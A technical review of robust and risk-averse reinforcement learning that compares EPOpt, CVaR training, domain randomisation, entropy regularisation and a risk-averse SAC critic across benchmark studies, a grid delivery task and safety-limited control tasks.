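Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments generalised better overall than the specialised methods. EPOpt improved on its base algorithm only when it was used with PPO and the feed-forward network, and then mainly on the three tasks with continuous actions. However, that combination had the highest interpolation score in the study.

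The interpolation scores for single tasks show where this came from:

| Task | A2C | PPO | EPOpt with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Mountain car | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| Acrobot | 72.9 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Pendulum | 99.9 | 31.8 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 92.0 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Hopper | 11.0 | 39.7 | 80.8 |

Nearly all of EPOpt's advantage over PPO comes from the pendulum and the hopper. The pendulum result probably has little to do with robustness. Plain PPO never succeeded on the fixed pendulum either, while EPOpt with PPO succeeded every time, so EPOpt seems to have helped PPO learn the task in the first place. One possible reason is that EPOpt gathers 100 complete episodes before each update, whereas plain PPO updates after at most 512 steps. A2C solved the pendulum without EPOpt.

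Compared with the better of the two ordinary algorithms, EPOpt therefore gave a large gain only on the hopper, where its designers had already reported one. Even there, results varied widely across the five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 29 points for EPOpt and 17 for PPO. On the fixed hopper, EPOpt scored 58.6 with a standard deviation of 47.5, as would be expected if three repetitions mastered the task and two failed completely.

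RL² did worse than the ordinary algorithms on average. It kept its memory for two episodes in the same environment and received its previous actions and rewards as inputs, so it had the information needed to identify the environment. The theoretical guarantees for policies with memory assume that training finds the best one, and here it usually didn't. When Packer and colleagues shortened the memory to one episode, RL² with A2C rose to 65.2 on interpolation, still below the 72.2 of plain A2C with a recurrent network. They suspect that recurrent networks were hard to train. Plain PPO also did poorly with a recurrent network, which supports this.

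Half-cheetahs trained with the ordinary algorithms on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but apparently harder to knock over. Training can thus produce a cautious policy without a risk-averse objective, if falls are common enough to lower the average return.

### Why training on the worst tenth can lose

At ε = 0.1, EPOpt's original hopper updates used only 24 of every 240 episodes, though each of the other 216 took as much computation to simulate. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an update based on 24 episodes is roughly three times as noisy as one based on 240. Basing each update on 240 episodes at the same ε would require simulating 2,400.

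Packer and colleagues trained EPOpt on smaller batches than its designers had used. For the first 100 rounds, it trained on all 100 episodes in each round. For the remaining 50 rounds, it trained on only the worst ten per round, or 500 of 5,000 episodes in total. Ten episodes per update is fewer than the 12 at which gains had levelled off in the designers' own tests.

The surviving episodes are also a poor guide to what works. In the standard method for CVaR, which Greenberg and colleagues analyse, the update to the policy is

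$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\,g_i ,$$

where N is the number of episodes, q̂ is the estimated return at the edge of the worst fraction ε, and gᵢ is the change to the network that would make the actions of episode i more likely. No retained return exceeds q̂, so every weight is negative or zero. The update can push the policy away from bad actions but never directly towards good ones. For the ten returns used earlier and ε = 0.2, q̂ is 300. The episode with a return of 100 gets a weight of −200, the one with 300 gets zero, and the whole update depends on a single episode. EPOpt's baseline softens this, because a bad episode that went better than the other bad ones still counts in favour of its actions.

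In the guarded maze described earlier, Greenberg and colleagues found that up to half the episodes in a training batch took the long, safe path, but none of these were among the worst 5%. Larger batches don't help, since they only make it more certain that the worst 5% are all failures. Starting from a policy trained on average return doesn't help either, because that policy has already learned the short path past the guard.

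In the maze, the policy learned the long path only when training combined both remedies, the gradual schedule and the sampler of hard conditions. The schedule lowered the retained fraction of episodes from 100% to 5% over the first 80% of training, so the policy was still learning from about 41% of episodes halfway through. With the sampler alone, the policy never learned from the long path. With the schedule alone, it saw the long path but preferred the short one, because guards were too rare in the data.

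In a driving game judged on the worst 1% of episodes, standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even by that measure, while the combined method's cost was 28% lower than that of either. In a task of allocating servers to user requests, standard CVaR training kept eight servers running at all times, while the combined method ran five and added more at peaks. The sampler needs control over the training conditions, which a randomised simulator provides. Someone must also choose a family of distributions for those conditions, and the combined method works only with algorithms that adjust the policy directly from sampled episodes.

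Other remedies have their own requirements. The cap in *Return Capping* gives the right answer when it equals the return at the edge of the worst fraction of episodes under the best policy, a value nobody knows before training. Luo and Delage note that the best policy for CVaR generally depends on what has happened so far in the episode. In the six-task study, EPOpt worked only with the network that has no memory.

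Blindness to success may also explain part of the pattern that Packer and colleagues attribute to continuous actions. In the mountain car and acrobot tasks, every step gives a reward of −1 until the goal or the time limit, so all episodes that never reach the goal have the same return. If more than a tenth of episodes fail this way, the worst tenth all have the same return, as in the maze. The continuous tasks have finely graded rewards, so equal returns are unlikely. The study can't separate the two explanations, because the tasks with continuous actions are also the ones with graded rewards.

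### How far the 2018 result can be trusted

The study is unusually thorough for its time. Packer and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings for every method and repeated the whole search five times, for a total of 49,410 experiments. But for each network, they tried 36 settings for A2C and 9 for PPO, and only 3 for EPOpt with PPO. They never varied EPOpt's batch size, its ε or when it switched to the worst tenth. A better search might have raised EPOpt's scores.

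The training budget was also small. EPOpt's designers had trained their randomised hoppers for 48,000 episodes, more than three times this budget. The small budget affected EPOpt with A2C most, probably because A2C normally updates after 5 to 15 steps, but under EPOpt it had to wait for 100 episodes and so had only 150 rounds of updates. This mismatch explains its near-total failure on the fixed tasks better than caution does.

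The scores measure how often a policy succeeds, whereas EPOpt tries to improve performance in the worst tenth of environments. The extreme settings were also not always difficult. In mountain car, A2C scored 84.1 on interpolation and 89.7 on extrapolation, because many of the extreme settings gave the car a strong push that carried it up the hill easily.

A2C and PPO date from 2016 and 2017, and A2C could barely control even the fixed hopper. Later algorithms reuse stored experience and learn such tasks more reliably, so they are a better test of what the objective contributes.

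### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, built all their methods on one algorithm, TD3, and trained them for five million steps on five simulated bodies, each with three varied parameters. One method was plain domain randomisation. Another, M2TD3, trains the policy against an adversary that picks the parameters with the lowest predicted return. Its value network takes the parameters as an input, so it can estimate which environment is worst without discarding data from the others. A third, RARL, uses an adversary that pushes the robot during the episode. They scaled the scores so that TD3 trained in one environment gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

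| Method | Average environment | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 |

Each objective did best on its own measure, as the theory would suggest, but the scores behind the average differed greatly between robots. In the worst environment, domain randomisation scored 0.06 on a four-legged robot and 1.07 on the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah score was slightly above that of the method trained for the worst case, perhaps because the half-cheetah stays balanced even when its mass or friction changes. On some robots, results varied so much across the ten repetitions that the rankings mean little. RARL's average was lower than that of training in a single environment, which suggests that worst-case training can make a policy worse almost everywhere.

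*Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest recent counterpart to EPOpt's comparison. On the moon-landing task and two robot-arm tasks, it compared uniform sampling with a method that simulates many environments and trains on the worst. Training on the worst gave poor results both on average and in the worst tenth. This agrees with Packer and colleagues, even though Qu and colleagues used newer algorithms and seven repetitions.

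They attribute the problem to a lack of variety in the selected environments. For example, if the weakest engines make landing hardest, a method that keeps the hardest 1 in 64 candidates from engine strengths between 4 and 20 would train only on strengths between 4 and 4.25. The difficulty predictor of Wang and colleagues had the same problem on a simulated walker, where its performance collapsed when it chose from a pool eight times the size of its training batch.

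The new method in *Fast and Robust* also predicts difficulty, but it scores whole batches and adds a bonus for environments that lie far apart:

$$\text{score of a batch}=\sum_i \hat\ell_i+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\lVert \xi_i-\xi_j\rVert^2 .$$

Here ℓ̂ᵢ is the predicted difficulty of environment i, ξᵢ its parameters, and γ the weight on variety. With pools 64 times the batch size, the method beat uniform sampling in the worst tenth by more than 8% on all three tasks and by 73% on the moon landing. Its average return was no lower, and on one arm task it matched uniform sampling's best average return in less than half the training steps. So the losses in 2018 come at least partly from how EPOpt finds hard environments and what it discards, and they don't show that attention to hard environments is a mistake.

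*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), the broadest recent benchmark, tested 20 algorithms on 220 altered versions of standard tasks. In a separate test of different kinds of change, domain randomisation combined with the algorithm SAC did best when the physics changed or actions arrived late, while policies trained against an adversary that distorts their observations did best with noisy sensors or actions. The benchmark leaves the question of worst-case training partly open because it includes RARL but no method that trains on the worst fraction of randomised environments. RARL was also built on two older algorithms, PPO and TRPO, so comparing it with randomised SAC mixes the effect of the objective with that of the algorithm.

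In the walking and hopping tasks, the randomised policies had trained on changes of up to 10% in gravity, body shape and motor strength, but the tests used changes of up to 40%. Across all tasks and robust methods, the lead over standard training shrank from 10.3 points for the smallest changes to 5.1 for the largest.

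## A delivery task comparing altered training data with a risk-averse objective

In the benchmark studies, the effect of the objective was hard to separate from the effects of batch size, base algorithm and tuning. Enders and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using one algorithm and one small delivery task. They trained on a single pattern of customer demand and tested three remedies, which were altering the training data, changing the objective, and rewarding the policy for keeping its actions random. The task stands in for problems such as dispatching taxis or ambulances, where demand can move to other parts of town.

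### Items on a five-by-five grid

An agent moves around a grid of 25 cells for 200 steps. At each step it stays put or moves one cell up, down, left or right, and each move reduces its reward by 1. Items appear at random and disappear after ten steps unless the agent reaches them first. The agent can carry one item at a time and receives a reward of 15 for each item it delivers to a fixed target cell. A round trip from the target to collect an item d cells away therefore earns a net reward of 15 − 2d.

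The environment parameter that changes is the item distribution, which gives each cell's chance of producing an item at each step. Enders (2024) reports the same experiment in the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* and labels the twelve distributions Gradient 1 to Gradient 9, Uniform, 3 hot spots and Unstructured. Training used Gradient 1, and the tests used all twelve. For each distribution, the team generated 1,000 episodes of item arrivals and used 800 for training, 100 for choosing between trained policies and 100 for testing. Training lasted two million steps, enough to replay each of the 800 episodes about twelve times.

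The policy network received the current positions of the agent, the target and the items, along with the time each item had left. It had no memory, so it couldn't detect during an episode that items had started to appear in unusual places.

### Scoring against a greedy rule

The baseline was a simple greedy rule. An agent following it delivers any item it is carrying by the shortest route. Otherwise the agent heads for the most profitable item it can reach in time, switches if a better one appears, and waits at the target when no item is worth fetching. The rule uses no information about where items usually appear, so its choices don't rely on that distribution staying the same. A learned policy can beat it by moving the agent towards promising cells before anything appears there, but those moves are wasted once items mostly appear elsewhere.

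Enders and colleagues scored each policy by how much of the achievable gain over the greedy rule it obtained:

$$\text{score}=\frac{R_{\text{policy}}-R_{\text{greedy}}}{R_{\text{trained on the test distribution}}-R_{\text{greedy}}}.$$

The reference policy in the denominator comes from ordinary training on the test distribution. Suppose the greedy rule earns 150 on a shifted distribution and the reference policy earns 160. A policy that earns 152 then scores 20%, and one that earns 155.3 scores 53%. A policy that does worse than the greedy rule scores below zero.

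The percentages can make small differences look large. In the invented example, 33 percentage points amount to 3.3 units of reward, much less than the payment for one delivery. Enders and colleagues note that advanced methods typically beat greedy rules by only a few percent on such problems, though even that is worth a lot to a large fleet.

### Three changes to one algorithm

All the policies used a version of soft actor-critic (SAC) for tasks with a short list of possible actions. SAC trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy and gives a probability π(a|s) for each action a in state s. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. SAC also pays a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy

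$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s),$$

which is zero if the policy always picks the same action and reaches log 5, about 1.61, if all five actions are equally likely. The objective is the average of the discounted sum of r + αℋ, where r is the reward at each step and α sets the size of the bonus.

For ordinary training, the team used a bonus of between 0.1 and 0.3 to encourage exploration, then set it to zero after 800,000 steps. They tuned this schedule for performance on Gradient 1. The three remedies each changed one thing:

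- With altered data, each item in the training episodes had a fixed chance of moving to a cell drawn uniformly from the grid.
- With entropy regularisation, α fell to a smaller positive value instead of zero and stayed there until the end.
- With the risk-averse objective, the entropic risk measure replaced the average return.

The altered training data mixes original and uniform locations in the same proportion in every episode, so the policy trains in one environment with more widely spread demand. Domain randomisation with one draw per episode would instead change the environment between episodes. The study did not test a version that drew a new distribution for each episode and gave the policy memory. That might have done even better, since 200 steps is plenty of time for a policy to learn where items are appearing.

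### The scores with and without a shift

| Training | Score on the original distribution | Average score on the eleven others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 100% by definition | 20% |
| Risk-averse objective | up to 114% | up to 53%, at β = −2 |
| Entropy regularisation | falls as α rises | up to 60% |
| Altered data | rises slightly, then falls as more items move | about 60–80% once at least 40% of items move |

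Ordinary training lost four fifths of its advantage over the greedy rule when demand shifted. All three remedies recovered a good part of the lost advantage, and altered data recovered the most. Only the risk-averse objective also improved results on the original distribution at the settings that helped most under a shift.

Enders and colleagues write that the gain over the greedy rule improved by "up to 114 percentage points", which would literally mean a score of 214%. They almost certainly mean 114% of the ordinary policy's gain, because the axis of the corresponding graph in the thesis ends at 120%. A score above 100% shows that the reference policy is not an upper bound, although the paper treats it as one.

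Better results on the original distribution are surprising for an objective that sacrifices average return for safety. Enders and colleagues cite earlier work with the same pattern and suggest that penalising variance makes training more stable, which helps it find a better policy. One of their examples is an early version of *DSAC*, whose critic learns the whole distribution of returns, not just their average.

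As β became more negative, scores under a shift rose until β = −2, then declined unevenly and finally collapsed. Combining risk aversion with entropy regularisation did not improve on the best result of either method alone. Stronger L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large network weights, did not help under a shift, and too much produced a policy that never moved.

### Is the risk-averse objective superior?

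In their abstract, Enders and colleagues call their algorithm "superior" to ordinary SAC and to both of the other remedies. Their results support this for ordinary SAC but not for altered data, at least for performance under a shift, and they acknowledge that altered data gave better robustness. In their conclusion, they base the claim instead on a better trade-off between original and shifted performance and on wider applicability.

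The trade-off calculation compares the risk-averse policy at β = −2 only with the entropy-regularised one at α = 0.05. It takes a weighted average of each policy's score on the original distribution and its average score on the shifted ones. The risk-averse policy has the higher weighted average if the original distribution gets a weight of at least 37%. An operator could read this weight as the probability that demand will stay as it was in training. If α = 0.05 is also the setting that scored 60% under a shift, the threshold implies that the risk-averse policy led by about 12 points on the original distribution, because a 12-point lead there at a weight of 0.37 balances a 7-point deficit on the shifted distributions at 0.63.

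Enders and colleagues did not make this calculation for altered data, but their figures put bounds on the result. With equal weights, the risk-averse objective averages at most (114 + 53)/2 = 83.5%. A policy trained on altered data that scores 80% under a shift would need to keep 87% on the original distribution to match this, and one that scores 60% would need 107%. The ranking therefore depends on how many items the designer moves and how much of its original performance the policy keeps, so it can't be determined from the 37% threshold.

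A better argument for the risk-averse objective is that it applies more widely, since altering the data requires control over the training environment and some idea of how to alter it. Both requirements are easy to meet in this task. Items appear regardless of what the agent does, so altering the data only means editing a list of locations, and adding uniform noise requires no knowledge of the coming shift. A taxi company that trains on recorded requests could do the same. The argument is stronger for a robot that learns on real hardware, because nobody can edit the friction there.

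Uniform noise may also have suited the chosen tests. The uniform distribution is one of the eleven shifted distributions, so a policy trained with every item moved has already trained on that test. This can explain only a small part of the result. If a policy scored 100% on the uniform test, an average of 60 to 80% over all eleven would still mean 56 to 78% over the other ten. The noise probably helped more by covering cells that produced few items in training. If a corner cell originally gets 0.1% of the items, moving 40% of them uniformly raises its share to about 1.7%. This noise might help less when a shift concentrates demand in one small area, but the paper combines all eleven tests into one average, so we can't check this. The team tried no other kind of noise, so we also don't know how much worse a policy would perform if the alteration were poorly chosen.

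The small number of training runs is a bigger problem. For each setting, Enders and colleagues trained three policies from different random seeds and tested only the one with the best validation reward. The 53% for risk aversion and the 60% for entropy regularisation therefore each come from a single policy, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The result for altered data is somewhat more reliable because they repeated this selection on three separately altered datasets and averaged the results of the three selected policies. Testing only the best of three policies also hides training failures, such as those from some seeds when β was strongly negative.

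The 53% is also the best score over many values of β, picked using the results of the shifted tests. An operator who doesn't know how demand will change can't choose β this way, and the same applies to α. Scores with altered data were less sensitive to tuning, staying at roughly 60 to 80% for all proportions of altered data from 40% upwards. On this evidence, editing the training data is the better choice for someone who can do it and is mainly worried about a shift.

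### Deriving a risk-averse critic

Ordinary SAC updates its critic from stored transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The risk-averse version needs a matching rule for the entropic measure. The derivation is easier to follow without the entropy bonus, which is zero for most of training anyway. Write G for the discounted return after taking action a in state s, and define

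$$Q(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta G}\mid s,a\big].$$

The return splits into the immediate reward and the discounted return from the next step, G = r + γG′. The exponential turns this sum into a product:

$$e^{\beta Q(s,a)}=e^{\beta r}\;\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta\gamma G'}\big].$$

Now fix the next state s′ and the next action a′. The remaining average is of (e^{βG′})^γ. If γ is close to 1, it is approximately the average of e^{βG′} raised to the power γ, which is e^{βγQ(s′,a′)}. The step is exact for γ = 1, and the experiment used 0.99. Substituting and taking logarithms gives

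$$Q(s,a)=r+\frac1\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{s',a'}\big[e^{\beta\gamma Q(s',a')}\big].$$

This is a risk-averse version of the Bellman equation, the recursion used in dynamic programming. The average inside the logarithm is over both the random transition to s′ in the environment and the random action a′ drawn from the policy.

Enders and colleagues first trained a critic to predict e^{βQ} directly, as Noorani and colleagues had done. A single stored transition then gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, because no logarithm is applied to the average. In practice the method failed, and for negative β the agent learned never to move. Enders and colleagues suspect that the exponential scale made learning unstable. At β = −1, for example, values of 10 and 20 become 0.000045 and 0.000000002, and the difference between these barely affects the squared error used to train the network.

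They therefore returned to predicting Q itself. The sum over the five possible next actions is easy to compute, since the actor supplies their probabilities. The average over next states is not, because each stored transition contains only the one next state that actually occurred. They put that one state in place of the average:

$$\hat Q=r+\frac1\beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,e^{\beta\gamma Q(s',a')}.$$

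Training moves Q(s, a) towards this target. Nothing else in SAC changes, so the method is easy to adopt. According to the paper, the target is a biased estimate of the correct one but still works well.

### What one recorded next state does to the objective

The bias has a direction, and it removes much of the risk aversion. The published formula implies this, although Enders and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose the same state and action lead sometimes to one next state and sometimes to another. Each stored transition produces its own target, and a critic trained on squared errors settles at the average of the targets:

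$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\,r+\frac1\beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,e^{\beta\gamma Q(s',a')}\Big].$$

The average over next states is now outside the logarithm, so the critic is risk-neutral about the environment's transitions and pessimistic only about the policy's choice of action.

For example, let β = −1 and γ = 1, with no immediate reward, and suppose the future value is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The entropic measure is then −log(0.9e^{−10} + 0.1), about 2.3, compared with an expected value of 9.

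| Source of the gamble | Correct value | Value under the published target |
|---|---|---|
| The policy picks between two actions at random | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| The environment picks between two next states | 2.3 | 9 |

In the second row, each target involves only one next state, so the logarithm undoes the exponential and returns either 10 or 0. With nine targets of 10 for every target of 0, the average is 9, as in risk-neutral training. The experiment replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly once an error exceeds a limit, here 2, and so reduces the influence of outliers. The critic in the example would then settle at about 9.8, giving the rare bad outcome even less weight than a plain average does.

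In the delivery task, the agent's moves are deterministic, and the only random part of the next state is where new items appear. The distribution shift also changes where they appear. The published critic therefore averages over the uncertainty about demand that the risk-averse objective was supposed to penalise.

The remaining pessimism also fades. If the policy always picks the same action in s′, the sum has a single term and the target becomes the ordinary r + γQ(s′, a′). Once the entropy bonus ends after 800,000 steps, nothing rewards random actions, and the actor can settle on the action with the highest value. β matters less as the policy becomes less random.

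Chance may explain part of the rise from 20% to 53% in the score under a shift, since only one policy was tested per setting, but chance alone would not readily produce scores that improved as β moved from 0 to −2. One possible explanation is that early in training, when actions are still quite random, the critic favours states in which no likely action has a low value, and this preference could persist until the end. Another is that the target, which is never higher than the average over next actions, counteracts overestimation. Critics tend to overestimate the value of some actions, which is why SAC already trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Lowering the estimates further might help on any distribution, including the original one. Neither of these two explanations involves caution about demand, and the experiment can't separate them.

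The paper's theory doesn't fill this gap. Enders and colleagues prove that each update improves the policy, but the proof assumes that β is close to zero and replaces the average of e^{βX} with e^{β times the average of X}. This replacement drops the variance term, which removes the risk aversion. The proof therefore gives little assurance for β = −2, especially since the team divided all rewards by their standard deviation before applying β.

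The implementation described in the paper may also overflow when β is negative. It subtracts the highest action value before taking exponentials, which prevents overflow when β is positive. When β is negative, the lowest value has the largest exponential, so subtracting the highest makes every exponent zero or positive, and a wide gap between action values could produce enormous numbers. The gaps in this task are probably too small for that, because the agent can undo a wrong move by stepping back. Subtracting the lowest value would be safer in a task where mistakes have serious consequences.

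### Critics that are cautious about the environment

A simulator can reduce this bias directly by generating several next states for the same state and action, so that the average over them can go inside the logarithm. In the example above, 20 sampled next states would give an average estimate of about 3.2, compared with 9 from a single sample and the correct value of 2.3. Some bias would remain because about 12% of these sets of 20 contain no bad outcome. For the delivery task, the extra sampling would take little computation because only the new items need redrawing.

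Ma, Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in *DSAC* by combining SAC with a critic that models the distribution of returns. This critic can learn from one next state at a time because it keeps good and bad outcomes separate instead of averaging them. The designer can then apply a risk measure to the learned distribution. Enders and colleagues considered this approach but decided against it because of the added complexity.

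*DR-SAC* maximises the entropy-regularised return under the worst transition probabilities within a set distance of the estimated ones. The distance is measured by relative entropy, which also appears in the dual form of the entropic measure. The method learns from a fixed dataset and handles continuous actions. In the delivery task, an objective of this type, unlike the single-sample critic, would prepare the policy for item arrivals less favourable than those in the data.

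Granados and Pacheco (2026) later addressed the difficulty with exponentials in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*. They say existing methods for the entropic measure have been restricted to simple tasks because they need noisy, numerically unstable updates. Their algorithm avoids representing the exponentiated values explicitly, and they report more stable training on risky versions of standard simulated-robot tasks.

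None of these papers repeats the comparison with altered training data. The thesis contains the same experiment and the same target formula. Enders leaves tests with several agents, real taxi data and other kinds of disturbance to future work. In August 2026, the Technical University of Munich's publication record still listed the study by Enders and colleagues as a working paper.

### Why random actions can make a policy robust

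Entropy regularisation, which is already part of SAC, did at least as well under a shift as the risk-averse objective. Many implementations keep the entropy bonus on throughout training and tune its weight α automatically. The ordinary policy that scored 20% had the bonus switched off because this gave the best results on Gradient 1, so some of its fragility came from tuning it closely to the training distribution.

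Intuitively, an entropy bonus helps because the policy learns many ways to do a task. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. A policy trained without the bonus always pushed the puck along the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The policy trained with the bonus used many routes, some of which the obstacle didn't block.

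Their first theorem makes this precise for changes in the reward. The argument is short for a single decision with α = 1. Suppose an adversary may lower the reward of each action a by an amount d(a), or raise it if d(a) is negative, subject to a budget:

$$\sum_a e^{d(a)}\le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

Because of the exponential, one large reduction uses up much more of the budget than several small ones. The policy loses Σπ(a)d(a) on average. The logarithm is concave, so

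$$\sum_a\pi(a)\big[d(a)-\log\pi(a)\big]\le\log\sum_a e^{d(a)}\le\varepsilon,$$

and the loss can be at most ε − ℋ(π). The adversary achieves this maximum by choosing d(a) = ε + log π(a), which hits the policy's favourite actions hardest. The worst-case reward is therefore

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]+\mathcal H(\pi)-\varepsilon .$$

Since ε doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the average reward plus the entropy bonus is the same as maximising the worst-case reward.

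In an example from the paper, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. A policy that always picks the first action earns 2, but if ε = 1, the adversary can reduce this to 1. The policy with the highest sum of reward and entropy picks the first action 73% of the time. It earns 1.73 without an adversary and at least 1.31 with one.

A change in demand or friction alters what happens next, not the reward for a given action, and here the theory is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine prove that entropy-regularised training maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of altered environments, but only if it uses a different, more pessimistic reward:

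$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r+\mathcal H[s'\mid s,a],$$

where T is the number of steps. The logarithm makes low rewards count for more. The second term favours states where the environment itself is unpredictable, since an adversary can exploit those less easily. Someone who wants to use the theorem has to know how random the environment is in each state, unless it is equally random everywhere and the term can be dropped. The theorem also assumes that all rewards are positive, so it doesn't apply directly to the delivery task, where every move costs 1.

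Even so, the theory predicts that robustness should need a fairly large α, because the set of altered environments grows with the policy's entropy. Eysenbach and Levine tested this by displacing the puck 20 steps into an episode. Policies trained with different values of α all did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest α coped with larger displacements. On a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. With small displacements, policies trained with and without the bonus both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded nearly every time, and beyond that both failed. In tests with changed body masses, SAC with a large α did about as well as, or better than, two algorithms built specifically for robustness.

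Adding random noise to a finished policy does not have the same effect as training with entropy regularisation. In a navigation task, the entropy-regularised policy acted with little randomness near costly regions and more where there was room. It often got around a new obstacle that the ordinary policy always hit. When the ordinary policy was given enough noise to get past the obstacle, it strayed into the costly regions.

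Whether entropy-regularised training produces a robust policy depends on the choice of reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, there is some reward for which this training produces the policy with the best worst-case performance over the set. But the construction sets that reward to log π*(a|s), where π* is the robust policy itself, so finding the reward requires solving the robust problem first.

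The delivery results only partly fit the prediction about α. Scores under a shift rose with α at first, then fell because too large a bonus stopped the policy from doing the task well. The setting used for the trade-off calculation, α = 0.05, is also small: with five actions, it adds at most 0.08 per step, in units of the standard deviation of the rewards. A plausible reason such a small bonus was enough is that many choices in this task are nearly equal. There are often two equally short routes to the same item, and a policy can vary between them without losing anything.

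## Five safety-limited tasks trained in one environment or in many

The risk-averse critic in the delivery task learned from one recorded next state at a time, which removed most of its caution about the environment. Queeney and Benosman (2023) avoid this in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* by generating several altered next states from each recorded one. Their tasks also limit how much unsafe behaviour a policy may show while collecting reward.

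### Reward with a limit on unsafe steps

The five tasks come from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems.

| Task | A step is unsafe if | Property changed in tests | Value in training | Range in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: swing up | the cart leaves a set stretch of track | Pole length | 1.0 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Two-legged walker: walk, run | a joint moves too fast | Torso length | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
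| Quadruped: walk, run | a joint bends too far | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and each unsafe step adds 1 to a separate total called the cost. The policy should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost at or below 100. For each task and method, Queeney and Benosman trained five policies for a million steps and ran each one for ten episodes in every altered environment.

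All the methods build on the same safe-training algorithm. It updates the policy to raise reward when the estimated cost is within the limit, and to lower cost when it isn't. This rule doesn't reward a policy for staying well below the limit. If unsafe steps help earn reward, as fast joint movements may help a walker run, training will tend to produce a policy whose cost is close to the limit of 100. Even a small change in the robot can then raise the cost above the limit.

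### Stretching and shrinking recorded movements

The method, risk-averse model uncertainty, collects data in the nominal environment only. From a recorded state s and next state s′ it makes altered next states

$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x),$$

where each coordinate of the state has its own x, drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2. If a joint turned from 10 to 15 degrees, the altered versions end somewhere between 14 and 16. Each critic update then works as follows:

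1. Make five altered versions of the next state.
2. For each version, compute a reward target and a cost target, the immediate amount plus the critic's discounted estimate of what follows.
3. Sort the reward targets from lowest to highest and the cost targets from highest to lowest.
4. Take a weighted average of each list, with the most weight on the first entry, and train the critic towards it.

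The weights come from a risk measure called the Wang transform. With Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the i-th of five targets gets

$$w_i=g\big(\tfrac{i}{5}\big)-g\big(\tfrac{i-1}{5}\big),\qquad g(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+0.75\big).$$

This gives weights of about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. For invented cost targets of 50, 36, 30, 24 and 20, the plain average is 32 and the weighted average is about 39. CVaR over the worst fifth would use only the 50, whereas this weighting includes all five targets.

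The reward and cost lists are sorted separately, so the policy learns to handle movements that lower its reward and possibly different ones that raise its cost. Queeney and Benosman use the dual form of the risk measure to prove that this amounts to planning for the worst permitted reweighting of the altered transitions at every state and action. The robot never enters an altered state, so the method could in principle train on real hardware.

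### How often the policies stayed within the limit

| Training | Tests within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered transitions, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Altered transitions, risk measure | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
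| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Reward and cost are averages relative to ordinary safe training in the same test environments.

The full method met the limit in 29 percentage points more of the tests than ordinary safe training. Altering the transitions and taking a plain average accounted for 23 of those points, and the risk measure added the other six. The risk measure had a larger effect on the average cost, which it reduced by a further quarter, from 0.67 to 0.51. Queeney and Benosman do not report whether six points is more than chance could produce with five policies per task.

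A plain average over the alterations helps even though they are as likely to shrink a movement as to stretch it. The two effects would cancel if cost were linear in the state, but near a boundary it isn't. Suppose the cart moves 1 cm in a step and stops 1 mm short of the edge of its permitted track. The recorded step has zero cost, but a quarter of the alterations stretch the movement by more than 10%, which puts the cart outside. The critic therefore learns that stopping so close to the edge has a cost, and the policy leaves a margin.

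Ordinary safe training with a stricter limit, say 50 instead of 100, would be a simpler way to get a margin. The table doesn't include this comparison, so we don't know how much of the improvement a stricter limit alone would have achieved. The size of the alterations also needed tuning, because larger ones made the policies safer but lowered their reward. Queeney and Benosman seem to have chosen theirs after comparing four sizes on the same altered robots they used for testing, so the 80% may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

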